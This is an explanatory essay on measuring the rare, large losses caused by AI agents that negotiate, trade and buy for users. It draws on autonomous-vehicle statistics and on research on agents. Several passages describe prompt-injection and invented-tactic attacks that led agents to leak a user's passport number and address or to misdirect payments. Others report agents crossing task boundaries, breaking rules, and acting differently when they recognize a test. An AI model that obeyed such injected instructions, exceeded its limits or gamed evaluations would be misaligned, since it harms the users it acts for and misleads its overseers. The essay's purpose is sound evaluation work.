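Users often get little notice before OpenAI removes a model. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would leave ChatGPT on February 13. At 50 jobs a year, that left time for two more. The Decoder reported notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, enough for about 4 and 12 jobs. A vendor can sometimes keep a model available for longer. The GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT in March 2026 but stayed available to companies building products on them, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT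 models*.

An agent can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to write more naturally and use fewer bullet points. The update may not have affected how the model negotiates, but a user can't tell from the name whether it did.

How much older results still count is disputed. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to other safety engineers, that any software update can invalidate earlier experience. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines the crashes from all its software releases. It says that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. But it evaluates each new version separately before putting it on the road, rather than approving it based on the combined record.

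An old record can't replace that evaluation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1 update in 20 introduces a fault that causes a tail loss in 1 of 100 jobs. Right after an update, the average probability of a tail loss is at least 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000, no matter how many clean jobs earlier versions did. That is close to the 1 in 1,500 at which agent B would only match agent A. If the new version then does 100 clean jobs, the chance that it has the fault falls from 5% to about 1.9%, and the average loss probability falls to about 1 in 5,300.

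Results from before an update should count in full if the update changed nothing that could cause a large loss, for example if it only changed the screen layout. If the agent gets a new model, new instructions or a new power, such as permission to sign contracts, the count should start again. A vendor that publishes a record should give the date of the last such change and the number of jobs the agent has done since.

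### Rougher markets and hostile sellers

An unchanged agent can become more dangerous when its surroundings change. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two fleets of AI agents that traded cryptocurrency for their users. In one fleet, most accounts held play money but traded at live prices. The agents placed leveraged bets, which multiply gains and losses, and the trading system forcibly closed, or liquidated, a bet once losses had used up most of the user's deposit.

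The typical agent chose 5x leverage whether prices were calm or volatile. In the calmest sixth of the 6,400 bets, 0.7% ended in liquidation, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. A user who judged the agents by their record in calm markets would have seen liquidations about six times as often as expected in volatile ones.

To correct for this, the user can keep a separate liquidation rate for each market condition and weight each rate by how often they expect to meet that condition. If half the user's future bets fall in calm markets and half in wild ones, the expected liquidation rate is half of 0.7% plus half of 4.3%, or 2.5%.

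Sellers are harder to account for than markets because they can learn how the agent behaves. An agent with thousands of users has the same weaknesses in every conversation, so a seller who finds wording that gets it to accept a bad clause can reuse it and tell others. In the play-money fleet, agents saw a list of the three tokens whose prices had risen most. They picked the token in third place 1.75 times as often as the unlisted token in fourth place, although the market conditions of the two were statistically the same. A seller who could get a product onto such a list would sell more of it without improving it.

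A record of jobs with honest sellers provides almost no information about this risk. Suppose an agent has done 4,500 clean jobs, just enough to show that B is better than A, and 5 of the sellers were hostile. Those five jobs rule out a loss probability above 45% against hostile sellers, but not a lower one. If 1 in 50 sellers is later hostile, as many as 0.9% of jobs could end in a tail loss, about 14 times the limit that the full record seemed to establish. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many hostile sellers the agent has faced, and a tester can raise that number quickly by playing the seller.

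### What a pooled record can settle

A pooled record combines one agent's results across many users. If 10,000 users each give B 50 jobs, the pooled record should contain about 500 tail losses in 500,000 jobs. If the jobs are independent, the number of losses would fall between 456 and 544 about 95% of the time, so the vendor would know that the loss probability was close to 1 in 1,000.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. It uses the formula for the number of jobs needed for a chance c of seeing a loss, with miles in place of jobs. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which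 would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. B's tail losses are much more common per job than road deaths are per mile, so 96 of them would take about 96,000 jobs, or fewer than ten from each of 10,000 users.

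By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
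|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

Three crashes are too few to measure the rate of serious injury precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate, but even 15% would be a great improvement. The pooled record is therefore enough to show which is safer by this measure on the streets compared.

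The more common outcomes became clear first. After 7.1 million miles, an early comparison found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). At 25.3 million miles, insurance data showed 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Researchers had data from 56.7 million miles when they divided the crashes into 11 types.

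We still don't know how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, although its fleet has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and their human death rate covers every kind of American road, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

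Splitting a pooled record into parts, such as cities, can leave each part too short to measure rare losses. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have had a 15% chance of driving that far without one.

It also matters who counts the crashes. Koopman warns that a company can choose a flattering comparison, for example by counting only the crashes that were mostly its own car's fault. An independent study of about 50 million driverless miles found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in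 Austin, where the sample was small.

Users of the same agent can differ even more than cities do. In the play-money trading fleet, 3.2% of all bets ended in liquidation. But agents that followed price trends and were set by their users to trade as often as possible made about 11% of the bets and accounted for 62% of the liquidations. About 18% of their bets ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest, so the pooled rate of 3.2% was wrong for nearly everyone. Before relying on a pooled record, a user should ask for the results of people with similar settings and similar jobs.

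### Losses with a shared cause

Pooling also adds less information when many jobs depend on the same event. Barton and colleagues' other fleet had 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency, all using the same model. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. The record would have contained 1,544 losses if the token had then become worthless, or 1,544 successes if it had doubled, even though the accounts had in effect made a single bet. Barton and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty in their results by treating each day's trades as a group.

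Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped results:

effective jobs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of jobs in the record, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between the results of two jobs in the same group. The correlation is 0 if the jobs are independent and 1 if they always end the same way.

Suppose B's 500,000 jobs are spread evenly over 100 companies, so m is 5,000, and the correlation between jobs with the same company is 0.05. The divisor is then about 251, so the record gives about as much evidence as 1,990 independent jobs. A clean record of that size would be enough to show that B is worth having, which requires 1,500 independent jobs, but not that B is better than A, which requires 4,500.

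Even a correlation as small as 0.05 can do this much damage. It could arise, for example, from the companies' contracts. Suppose 1 company in 51 uses a contract that leads to a tail loss in about 1 of 20 jobs, and all the other contracts are harmless. The overall loss probability is still about 1 in 1,000. But the chance that none of the 100 companies uses the bad contract is about 14%, so an agent as risky as B could quite easily complete half a million jobs without a tail loss. If one of the 100 did use it, about 255 users would each lose $30,000.

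Even if 20,000 users gave the agent a million jobs with the same 100 companies, the record would gain the equivalent of only about four independent jobs. Spreading the original 500,000 jobs over 1,000 companies would make them worth about 19,300 independent jobs. The clean record is still good evidence about the 100 companies and their current contracts, so the correction matters mainly to users who deal with other companies, or when a company rewrites its terms.

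A tester can't estimate r from a clean record, because there are no losses to compare. The tester has to judge it from what the jobs have in common, such as a company, contract or software update. If losses later cluster on one date or with one company, that is a sign that r is above zero.

### Losses that vary in size

Agent B always loses exactly $30,000, which makes the cost of its losses easy to calculate. Real losses vary, and the largest may be much rarer than the others. A Pareto law, which also describes the distribution of wealth fairly well, is a common model for this. If s is the smallest tail loss and a is a number called the exponent, the chance that a tail loss is larger than x is

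(s / x)^a

A lower exponent makes extreme losses more common. If the exponent a is above 1, the top fraction q of losses, ranked by size, makes up q^(1 − 1/a) of the total amount lost. The largest 1% of losses therefore make up about 22% of the total when a is 1.5 and about 66% when a is 1.1.

A record with ten tail losses has a 90% chance of containing none from the largest 1%. The table shows what someone would infer from such a record if the smallest tail loss is $10,000.

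| Exponent | Share of the total from the largest 1% | True average loss | Expected average of ten losses, none from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | $30,000 | $23,800 |
| 1.1 | 66% | $110,000 | $38,000 |

With the lower exponent, the error is large enough to reverse a decision. An agent with B's savings and loss probability would appear to gain about $22 a job if its average loss were $38,000. With the true average of $110,000, it loses about $50 a job, so a user who knows the loss probability exactly could still choose wrongly by underestimating the average loss.

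Waiting for more losses improves the estimate very slowly. Halving the typical error in an ordinary average takes four times as many results. With a tail exponent of 1.5, it takes eight times as many, and with an exponent of 1.1, about 2,000 times as many.

These exponents are illustrations, since nobody appears to have measured how the losses of household agents are distributed. In the play-money trading fleet, the 3.2% of bets that ended in liquidation accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing bets. A single loss that makes up a large share of the total is a warning sign in any record, because the next large loss could change the average again. It is safer to base a decision on the most that the user could owe under the agreements the agent signs. If a contract does not limit that amount, an average of past losses is not a substitute for a limit.

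### Losses that come late or go unreported

When an agent accepts a liability clause or chooses an insurance policy that covers less, the job can count as clean for years before a loss occurs. Suppose a clause can lead to a lawsuit at any time in the two years after signing, with the same chance each month. An agent signs 4,500 such contracts at a steady pace over a year, and nobody has sued by the end of it. On average, each contract has been through only 6 of its 24 months of risk, so the record provides about as much evidence as 1,125 contracts followed for the full two years. If there is still no lawsuit a year later, it provides as much evidence as 3,375 such contracts, even if the agent has done nothing in the meantime.

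The correction is to weight each job by the share of its risk that has already passed. Insurers do something similar when they set money aside for accidents that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim. The correction matters most for an agent whose workload is growing fast, because most of its jobs are recent.

Other losses are never recorded. Waymo cites government estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of crashes with injuries, are not reported to the police. It raises the human injury rate in its comparison to allow for this. Losses caused by an agent can also go unreported. A driver whose insurer refuses a claim may complain to the insurer and never connect the refusal with the agent that switched the policy six months earlier.

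If users report only a share s of tail losses, a record of n jobs with no reported loss gives as much evidence as s × n jobs with full reporting. If 32% of these losses go unreported, showing that B is better than A would take about 6,600 jobs without a reported loss instead of 4,500. A vendor can estimate how many losses go unreported by contacting a random sample of past customers, including those who have left. People who lost $30,000 are probably more likely than others to have cancelled, and an average over current customers leaves out those who did.

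Play-money records can also mislead. Barton and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator liquidated bets roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, and it charged none of the regular fees for holding a bet open. An agent with a good record in that simulator might have lost the user's deposit in the real market.

### Choosing the best of many agents

Even an honest and complete record can mislead when a buyer chooses an agent because its record is the best. Suppose 20 agents each have a 1 in 50 chance of a loss on each job, and each does 50 jobs. Each agent has a 36% chance of finishing without a loss, so about seven of them should. A buyer who sees only those seven records has no reason to suspect that those agents are as likely to cause a loss as the other 13.

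One remedy is to make the test stricter. To keep the chance of passing any bad agent among the 20 at 5%, the tester allows each bad agent only a 0.05 / 20, or 0.25%, chance of passing. The upper limit on the loss probability p after n clean jobs then rises from 3/n to about 6/n, so ruling out a loss probability of 1 in 50 takes about 300 clean jobs per agent instead of 150. Another remedy is to retest the agents that did best and ignore their first results. Only two or three of the seven would be expected to complete another 50 jobs without a loss.

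If the agents differ in how much risk they take, a short contest also favors the risky ones, as it favored B over A. The more agents a buyer tries, the more likely one of them is like B, and that agent will usually win.

Other fields have the same problem. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, work out how long it takes for skill to matter more than luck. If skill adds μ a year on average and results vary by σ a year, then after T years skill has added μ × T and luck has typically added or subtracted σ × √T. The two are equal when

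T = (σ / μ)²

For investments that return 5% to 10% a year and vary by 20% to 30%, it takes 4 to 36 years for the expected gain to be as large as the typical effect of luck. The same calculation works with jobs in place of years. A's advantage over B is about $10 a job and B's standard deviation is about $950, so it takes roughly 8,900 jobs for the advantage to match the typical effect of luck.

Sornette and colleagues also simulated groups of performers who differed in skill and in how much luck affected their results. They ranked the performers by their results in a trial period and compared how well each tenth did for the risk it took. In one group, the third to fifth tenths were a better choice than the top tenth when trials lasted up to a year, but the top tenth was best when trials were longer. Denrell and Liu (2012) similarly show in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When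 Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* that the most successful performers can be less skilled on average than those just below them.

Choosing from experience tends to make this mistake worse. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people who learned about a gamble by sampling its results gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read the odds, partly because small samples often didn't contain the rare outcome. Someone who tries several agents for a month each is also relying on small samples, which may not include a rare large loss.

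Records can fail to show which agents are better even when large losses are uncommon. In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2025 market data to have eight language models trade stock options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. In one task, the models traded around companies' earnings announcements, with 90 to 96 usable cases per model. In another, they traded options that expired the same day, over 102 daily sessions.

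Eight models make 28 possible pairs. Even if all the models were equally good, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would, on average, show a difference in one or two pairs, so the researchers used a stricter standard. By that standard, the only pair that differed in the earnings task was MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6-Terra, with MiniMax-M3 averaging 2.22 percentage points less per case, and no pair differed in the same-day task.

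GPT-5.6-Terra was the only model with a positive average in the earnings task, at 0.40% per case, but the 95% range ran from −1.10% to 1.95%. If its average stayed the same, it would take about 1,400 cases for the range to exclude zero. At the same pace, those cases would take more than 14 years, and OpenAI would probably have retired the model long before then.

These agents had the opposite pattern to B's. In both tasks, every model lost money in its median case, but together the models had 38 unusually large gains and only 5 unusually large losses. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.20% in its median same-day session but averaged a gain of 0.14% because of a few very good days. A handful of results determined the average, so it was a poor guide here too.

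The researchers first assumed almost no gap between the quoted price and the price at which a model could trade. When they used the market's typical gap of half a cent per contract, the three positive averages in the same-day task all fell below zero and the models' ranking changed.

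## How to find rare losses without waiting for them

An agent can complete thousands of jobs without a tail loss. An evaluator who can't wait for one can look for warning signs that are more common. The best place to start is the agreements the agent has already made, because reading them takes little work and needs no special access. The evaluator can then look at near misses, and after that run simulated jobs in which danger is common. The last method, forecasting losses from the riskiest test cases, usually needs the vendor's help.

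### Inspecting what the agent agreed to

Agent B may take many exposures for each one that ends in a loss. Suppose it takes an exposure in one job of five, and one exposure in 200 costs the user $30,000. The loss probability is still 1/5 × 1/200, or 1 in 1,000. Someone who waits for losses needs 2,995 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Someone who reads the agreements has a 1 in 5 chance of finding an exposure in each job, so 14 jobs are enough:

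1 − (4/5)^14 = 95.6%

At ten minutes a job, that is less than two and a half hours of work. It also requires no more openness than Foster and Young wanted from fund managers.

If an inspector finds no exposure in n jobs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the share of jobs with an exposure. Multiplying that by 1/200, the chance that an exposure leads to a loss, gives an upper limit on the probability of a loss. Showing that an agent with B's savings is better than A requires a limit below 1 in 1,503. This takes 23 inspected jobs with no exposure, or about 4,500 jobs without a loss if we judge only by outcomes.

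The number of jobs the inspector needs depends on the figure of 1 in 200, which has to come from somewhere other than the agent's record. Insurers publish claim rates for some risks, but there may be no figure for an unusual contract clause. If 1 exposure in 20 ends in a loss, the inspector needs about 225 jobs instead of 23. If the inspector has to assume every exposure ends in a loss, inspection needs as many jobs as waiting does. Even so, seeing a single exposure lets the user decide whether the saving is worth the risk, which a clean record never does.

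For most household jobs, five checks cover the exposures described so far:

- **Cover.** Compare the new policy with the old one. Look for lower limits, a higher deductible and new exclusions.
- **Cancellation terms.** Find out when the user can leave and at what cost, and whether the agent gave up an old contract that the user can't get back.
- **Seller protection.** Check who refunds the money if the goods never arrive.
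- **Liability.** Check who pays for damage and whether the contract states a maximum.
- **Irreversible disclosures.** Read the agent's messages for addresses, account numbers and the user's lowest acceptable price.

The last check matters because a contract doesn't show what the agent gave away during the negotiation. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) negotiate refunds, bills and sales for simulated users. Software checked each log for agreements worse than the user's limit, steps taken without a required approval, and disclosures of private facts. Of the 13,755 agreements, 48% contained at least one such breach. In 29% of those, the deal was better than the user's limit, so a score in dollars would have recorded a gain.

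The test also measured how much an agent loses by revealing the user's limit. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the value that a faithful agent could have won for the user. When Liu added one sentence that revealed the limit, the agent won nothing above it. That loss is a worst case, because the simulated opponents always exploited what they learned, and Liu says current AI opponents are less harsh. The models tested were also fairly small, and most ran without extended reasoning.

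An evaluator with thousands of jobs to check can have a language model do the first reading. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 read the transcripts of three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. It checked what each agent did and what it told the customer against the company's rules and records. Depending on the model and the tasks, 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. As an agent, GPT-5 had completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts. Once Cao and colleagues rejected runs with violations, no model managed more than 24%.

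These figures include misquoted policies and ignored preferences, so most of the violations probably did not risk a rare large loss. Still, they show that transcripts contain many violations that a success rate leaves out. The researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark itself, including contradictory scoring, so a person should check what the model flags before anyone acts on it.

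### When the inspector doesn't recognize the exposure

If an inspector overlooks half of B's exposures at random, they need to check 29 jobs instead of 14 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they recognize only one exposure in ten, they need to check 149, which is still far fewer than 2,995.

But inspectors rarely overlook things at random. Someone who doesn't understand liability clauses will miss all of them, so if B's exposures are all of that kind, more inspections won't help. A clean inspection report would then deserve no more trust than a clean record.

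One way to test an inspector is to plant clauses with known exposures in the agreements. An inspector who finds 8 of 10 planted clauses probably recognizes between 44% and 97% of clauses like them. But the test can only include kinds of clauses that somebody already knows about.

A better price, such as B's extra $20 a job, can point to an exposure nobody has recognized. If the inspector can't explain why a company accepted a lower price, it is worth asking the company what the standard contract includes that this one doesn't. The jobs with the biggest savings are the best place to search, but the inspector also needs a random sample of jobs to estimate how often the agent takes on exposures.

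### Near misses and broken limits

A near miss is an event that would have caused a tail loss if one more thing had gone wrong. A broken limit, such as an offer above the user's budget, is often the easiest kind to count. If an agent makes such an offer in 1 job of 75, and 1 seller in 20 would accept it, then 1 job in 1,500 ends in a purchase the user can't afford. In 50 jobs, there is a 49% chance of at least one excessive offer but only about a 3% chance of such a purchase.

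A failed attempt leaves the result unchanged, so someone has to look for these events in the logs. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents worked on tasks with a boundary they were not supposed to cross. A program that checked only the final answers missed 331 runs in which an agent crossed it. In 285 of those runs, the agent gained nothing by crossing, for example because the system blocked its request. The weakest model mentioned in the paper could rarely gain anything by crossing, but it still crossed 16 times without gain. A more capable version of the same agent might gain from the same crossings.

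Near misses predict losses well when both have the same cause and differ only by chance or by the other side's choice. The excessive offers meet this condition as long as the share of sellers who would accept them stays about the same.

Many broken rules have nothing to do with losses. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score and found that it had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. A frequent violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. That rule may matter to the company, but counting such violations would be a poor measure of the risk to anyone's money.

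Some losses also come without a warning to count. Shane Mac reported no trouble with his agent before it posted his bank balances. *SafetyDrift* (2026) modeled agents' work as a series of states, each with a certain chance of leading to the next. In some kinds of task, a violation suddenly became very hard to avoid after a certain point, but other kinds had no such point. Counting near misses is most useful for tasks that have one, because the evaluator knows which step to count.

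In the first four months of 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London office broke the bank's risk limits 330 times, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. The bank responded by changing how it measured risk, and its trades went on to lose about $6 billion. The regulator had received reports of the violations but was paying more attention to other parts of the bank. This case shows that people can fail to act on a warning, but not how reliable such warnings are, because trading desks that break hundreds of limits and lose nothing seldom make the news.

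A vendor with many users can measure how well a broken limit predicts a tail loss. Suppose it looks back at 500 tail losses and finds that the agent had broken a limit earlier in 60% of those jobs, compared with 5% of jobs that ended well. If 1 job in 1,000 ends in a tail loss, a job with a broken limit has about a 1.2% chance of one, 12 times the average. That would justify stopping the job and asking the user.

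A count of near misses also depends on people reporting them honestly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making reporting easy and protecting people who raise concerns. A vendor that rewards staff for low near-miss counts will probably get fewer reports, whether or not the agent improves.

### Simulated jobs with rare dangers made common

Inspection and near misses both depend on what has already happened to the agent, but in a simulation a tester can choose what happens. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 real jobs, a fraudster poses as a builder and asks for a $30,000 deposit. The tester runs 200 simulated jobs and puts the fraudster in half of them. The agent pays the deposit in 40 of those 100 jobs and loses nothing in the other 100.

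The raw loss rate of 20% is far too high, because the fraudster appeared 500 times as often as in real life. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each simulated job a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in real jobs / its probability in the test

A job with the fraudster has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and a job without him has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. The estimated loss probability is

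(40 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 200 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

Seeing 40 such losses would have taken about 100,000 real jobs. Allowing for chance in the 100 jobs with the fraudster, the true loss rate is probably between 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 2,000 jobs.

That range assumes the tester knows how common the fraudster is. In *TERMS-Bench*, the designers chose how often each type of opponent appeared, but nobody sets those shares in a real market. If the fraudster appears in 1 job in 200, the same test results give a loss probability of 1 in 500.

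The 100 jobs without a fraudster are a bigger weakness. By the rule of three, seeing no losses in them rules out only a loss probability above about 3% for such jobs. A single unexpected loss among them would add 1.998 / 200, or about 1 percentage point, to the estimate, which is 25 times as much as all 40 losses to the fraudster combined.

The figure of 1 in 2,500 covers only the danger that the tester wrote into the simulation. A trigger that nobody thought of has zero probability in the test, so the test never produces the loss it would cause, and reweighting the results can't correct for that. The estimate is therefore too low by however much that trigger contributes.

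Reports of real failures suggest triggers that a tester might not imagine. For the agents described earlier, a tester could set up two chat groups with similar names, pay with store credit instead of a card, or give conflicting instructions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 reported events and compares them with InjecAgent, a security test with 1,054 cases. The test covers only 3 of the registry's 12 categories of weak point, and every case involves an attacker, whereas the registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker.

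A registry can supply situations to test, but it can't be used to estimate how often each one occurs. About 24% of the registry's cases in which a generative AI agent acted involved actual harm, but Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects which events they collected, not the risk in use. Any simulation is also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Hostile counterparties

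Testers can easily simulate opponents who want to cheat the agent. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tested AI sellers with 50 invented buyers. Some made up personal crises to force the price below the seller's minimum, while others pretended to be confused by the payment page and asked for the seller's bank details.

Testing an agent against a difficult opponent doesn't always show how it would handle a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer to haggle and tested it against a seller that begged for a quick sale. The buyer scored 0.695, well above its 0.408 against GPT-5.4, so passing this test is weak evidence of how it would handle someone trying to harm its user.

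A tester can find out which tactics work by running the same negotiation several times and changing only the opponent's behavior. Liu did this with seven versions of each situation. Made-up deadlines had almost no effect on how often the models breached a duty to the user. Hidden instructions in the opponent's messages, known as prompt injection, raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points. In one case, Gemma-4-12B responded to a fake "compliance check" by giving its fictional user's passport number and home address.

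Models vary widely in how well they resist known attacks. InfoQ (2025) reported that in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market, strong prompt injection made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to a dishonest seller. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Microsoft, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the same attacks.

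The later study looked for attacks that human testers would be unlikely to try. The researchers had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from poker to Soviet history, into about 12 bargaining tactics. The seller valued each coffee bean at $4, so any lower price was a loss. One buyer claimed that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" limited the price of beans to $2. Another said that a mathematical fault in its wallet prevented it from paying more than $3.

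| Seller | Opponent | Rounds in which the seller lost money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary GPT-5.1 buyer | 0 of 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Buyer with invented tactics | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | Buyer with invented tactics | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Buyer with invented tactics | 17.1% |

The 1,000 ordinary rounds put GPT-5.1's loss rate at no more than 0.3%, by the rule of three. That limit applied only to ordinary buyers, and the loss rate against the invented tactics was higher. The losses were small, since all ten beans together were worth $40 to the seller. Huang and colleagues mention that newer models, including GPT-5.4, show a similar pattern in their then-unpublished work.

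The 0.5% is difficult to turn into a loss probability. If 1 buyer in 100 tried a random tactic from the collection, GPT-5.1 would lose money to such buyers in 1 in 20,000 sales. But a dishonest buyer who finds a tactic that nearly always works will keep using it, so the evaluator should check the agent's result against the most successful tactic as well as its average across all tactics.

### Rare mistakes by the model itself

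A language model can give different answers in the same situation. It might refuse a dangerous contract 9,999 times and sign it once. Importance weighting works better for this kind of rarity because a developer can calculate how likely the model was to give each answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by making an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. If the original would sign with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the unsafe version with a probability of 1 in 10, each of the unsafe version's signatures counts as one-thousandth of a signature. With 1,000 answers per question, most estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. In one of the paper's examples, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

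The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. A comment on the LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related shortcut, gives the example of an unsafe version that often calls people "numbskull" when the original is more likely to say "buffoon". The shortcut would then greatly underestimate how often the original insults people. Similarly, testing an unsafe agent that signs liability clauses would not reveal that the original's rare mistake is to drop insurance cover.

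Two other methods address this problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) searches for the failures that the original model is most likely to produce, which can also show the developer how those failures arise. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers from the original model and repeatedly shift their effort to those that seem closest to failure, without using an unsafe version of the model.

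All these methods need access that a customer rarely has, such as the model's internal signals or the probability of each word. Without that access, a tester can still search for a contract that tricks the agent. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't show how probable that failure is.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test cases

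A developer can also estimate the risk of failures that never occurred in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that some queries are more likely than others to cause a failure. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. If an agent signs a certain dangerous contract in 10 of 1,000 trials, that contract's elicitation probability is about 1%.

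Applied to an agent, the method would work as follows:

1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 contracts like those the agent will meet in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each contract, either by running it many times or by reading the probability of a dangerous answer from the model.
3. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of contracts score at least that high. For the highest it is about 1 in 1,000, and for the tenth about 10 in 1,000.
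5. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × score + b.
6. For n contracts in use, set the share to 1/n. The forecast score of the worst contract is −(ln n + b) / a, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of contracts grows tenfold. In this example, it shrinks by a third:

| Share of contracts at least this risky | Elicitation probability q | −ln q | Source |
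|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 6.91 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.07 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | 2.05 | Forecast |

The agent signed none of the tested contracts more than about 1% of the time. But among 100,000 contracts, it is forecast to sign the worst one about 13% of the time.

Running each contract often enough to measure a probability of 0.1% could take more than a million runs. Only the ten highest scores matter, so Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to produce one.

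The researchers checked their forecasts on sets of up to 100,000 queries. In the main test, the queries were attempts to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the other forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

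The errors were much smaller in some other tests, averaging a factor of about 1.5 when the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test set, and they didn't study deployments where the queries differ from those in the test.

### Why the forecast may fail for financial losses

Several of the method's assumptions would be doubtful for an agent like B. The method forecasts only what the model does, such as signing a contract. B takes on an exposure in one of every five jobs, so a few dozen jobs would reveal this without a forecast. The rare event is a customer getting sued, which turns one exposure in 200 into a loss, and running the model again doesn't measure how often that happens.

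The forecast also depends on the contracts in use resembling those in the test, but companies rewrite their terms and dishonest sellers adapt to the agent. Elicitation probabilities don't reflect the size of a loss, so a contract that could cost $300 counts the same as one that could cost $300,000.

A developer could use the amount lost as the risk score instead, but then the straight line may not fit. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if losses follow a Pareto law, very large losses are more common than the line implies, so the forecast tends to be too low. Using the logarithm of the loss would solve this problem, because under a Pareto law ln(share) falls in a straight line as ln(loss) rises.

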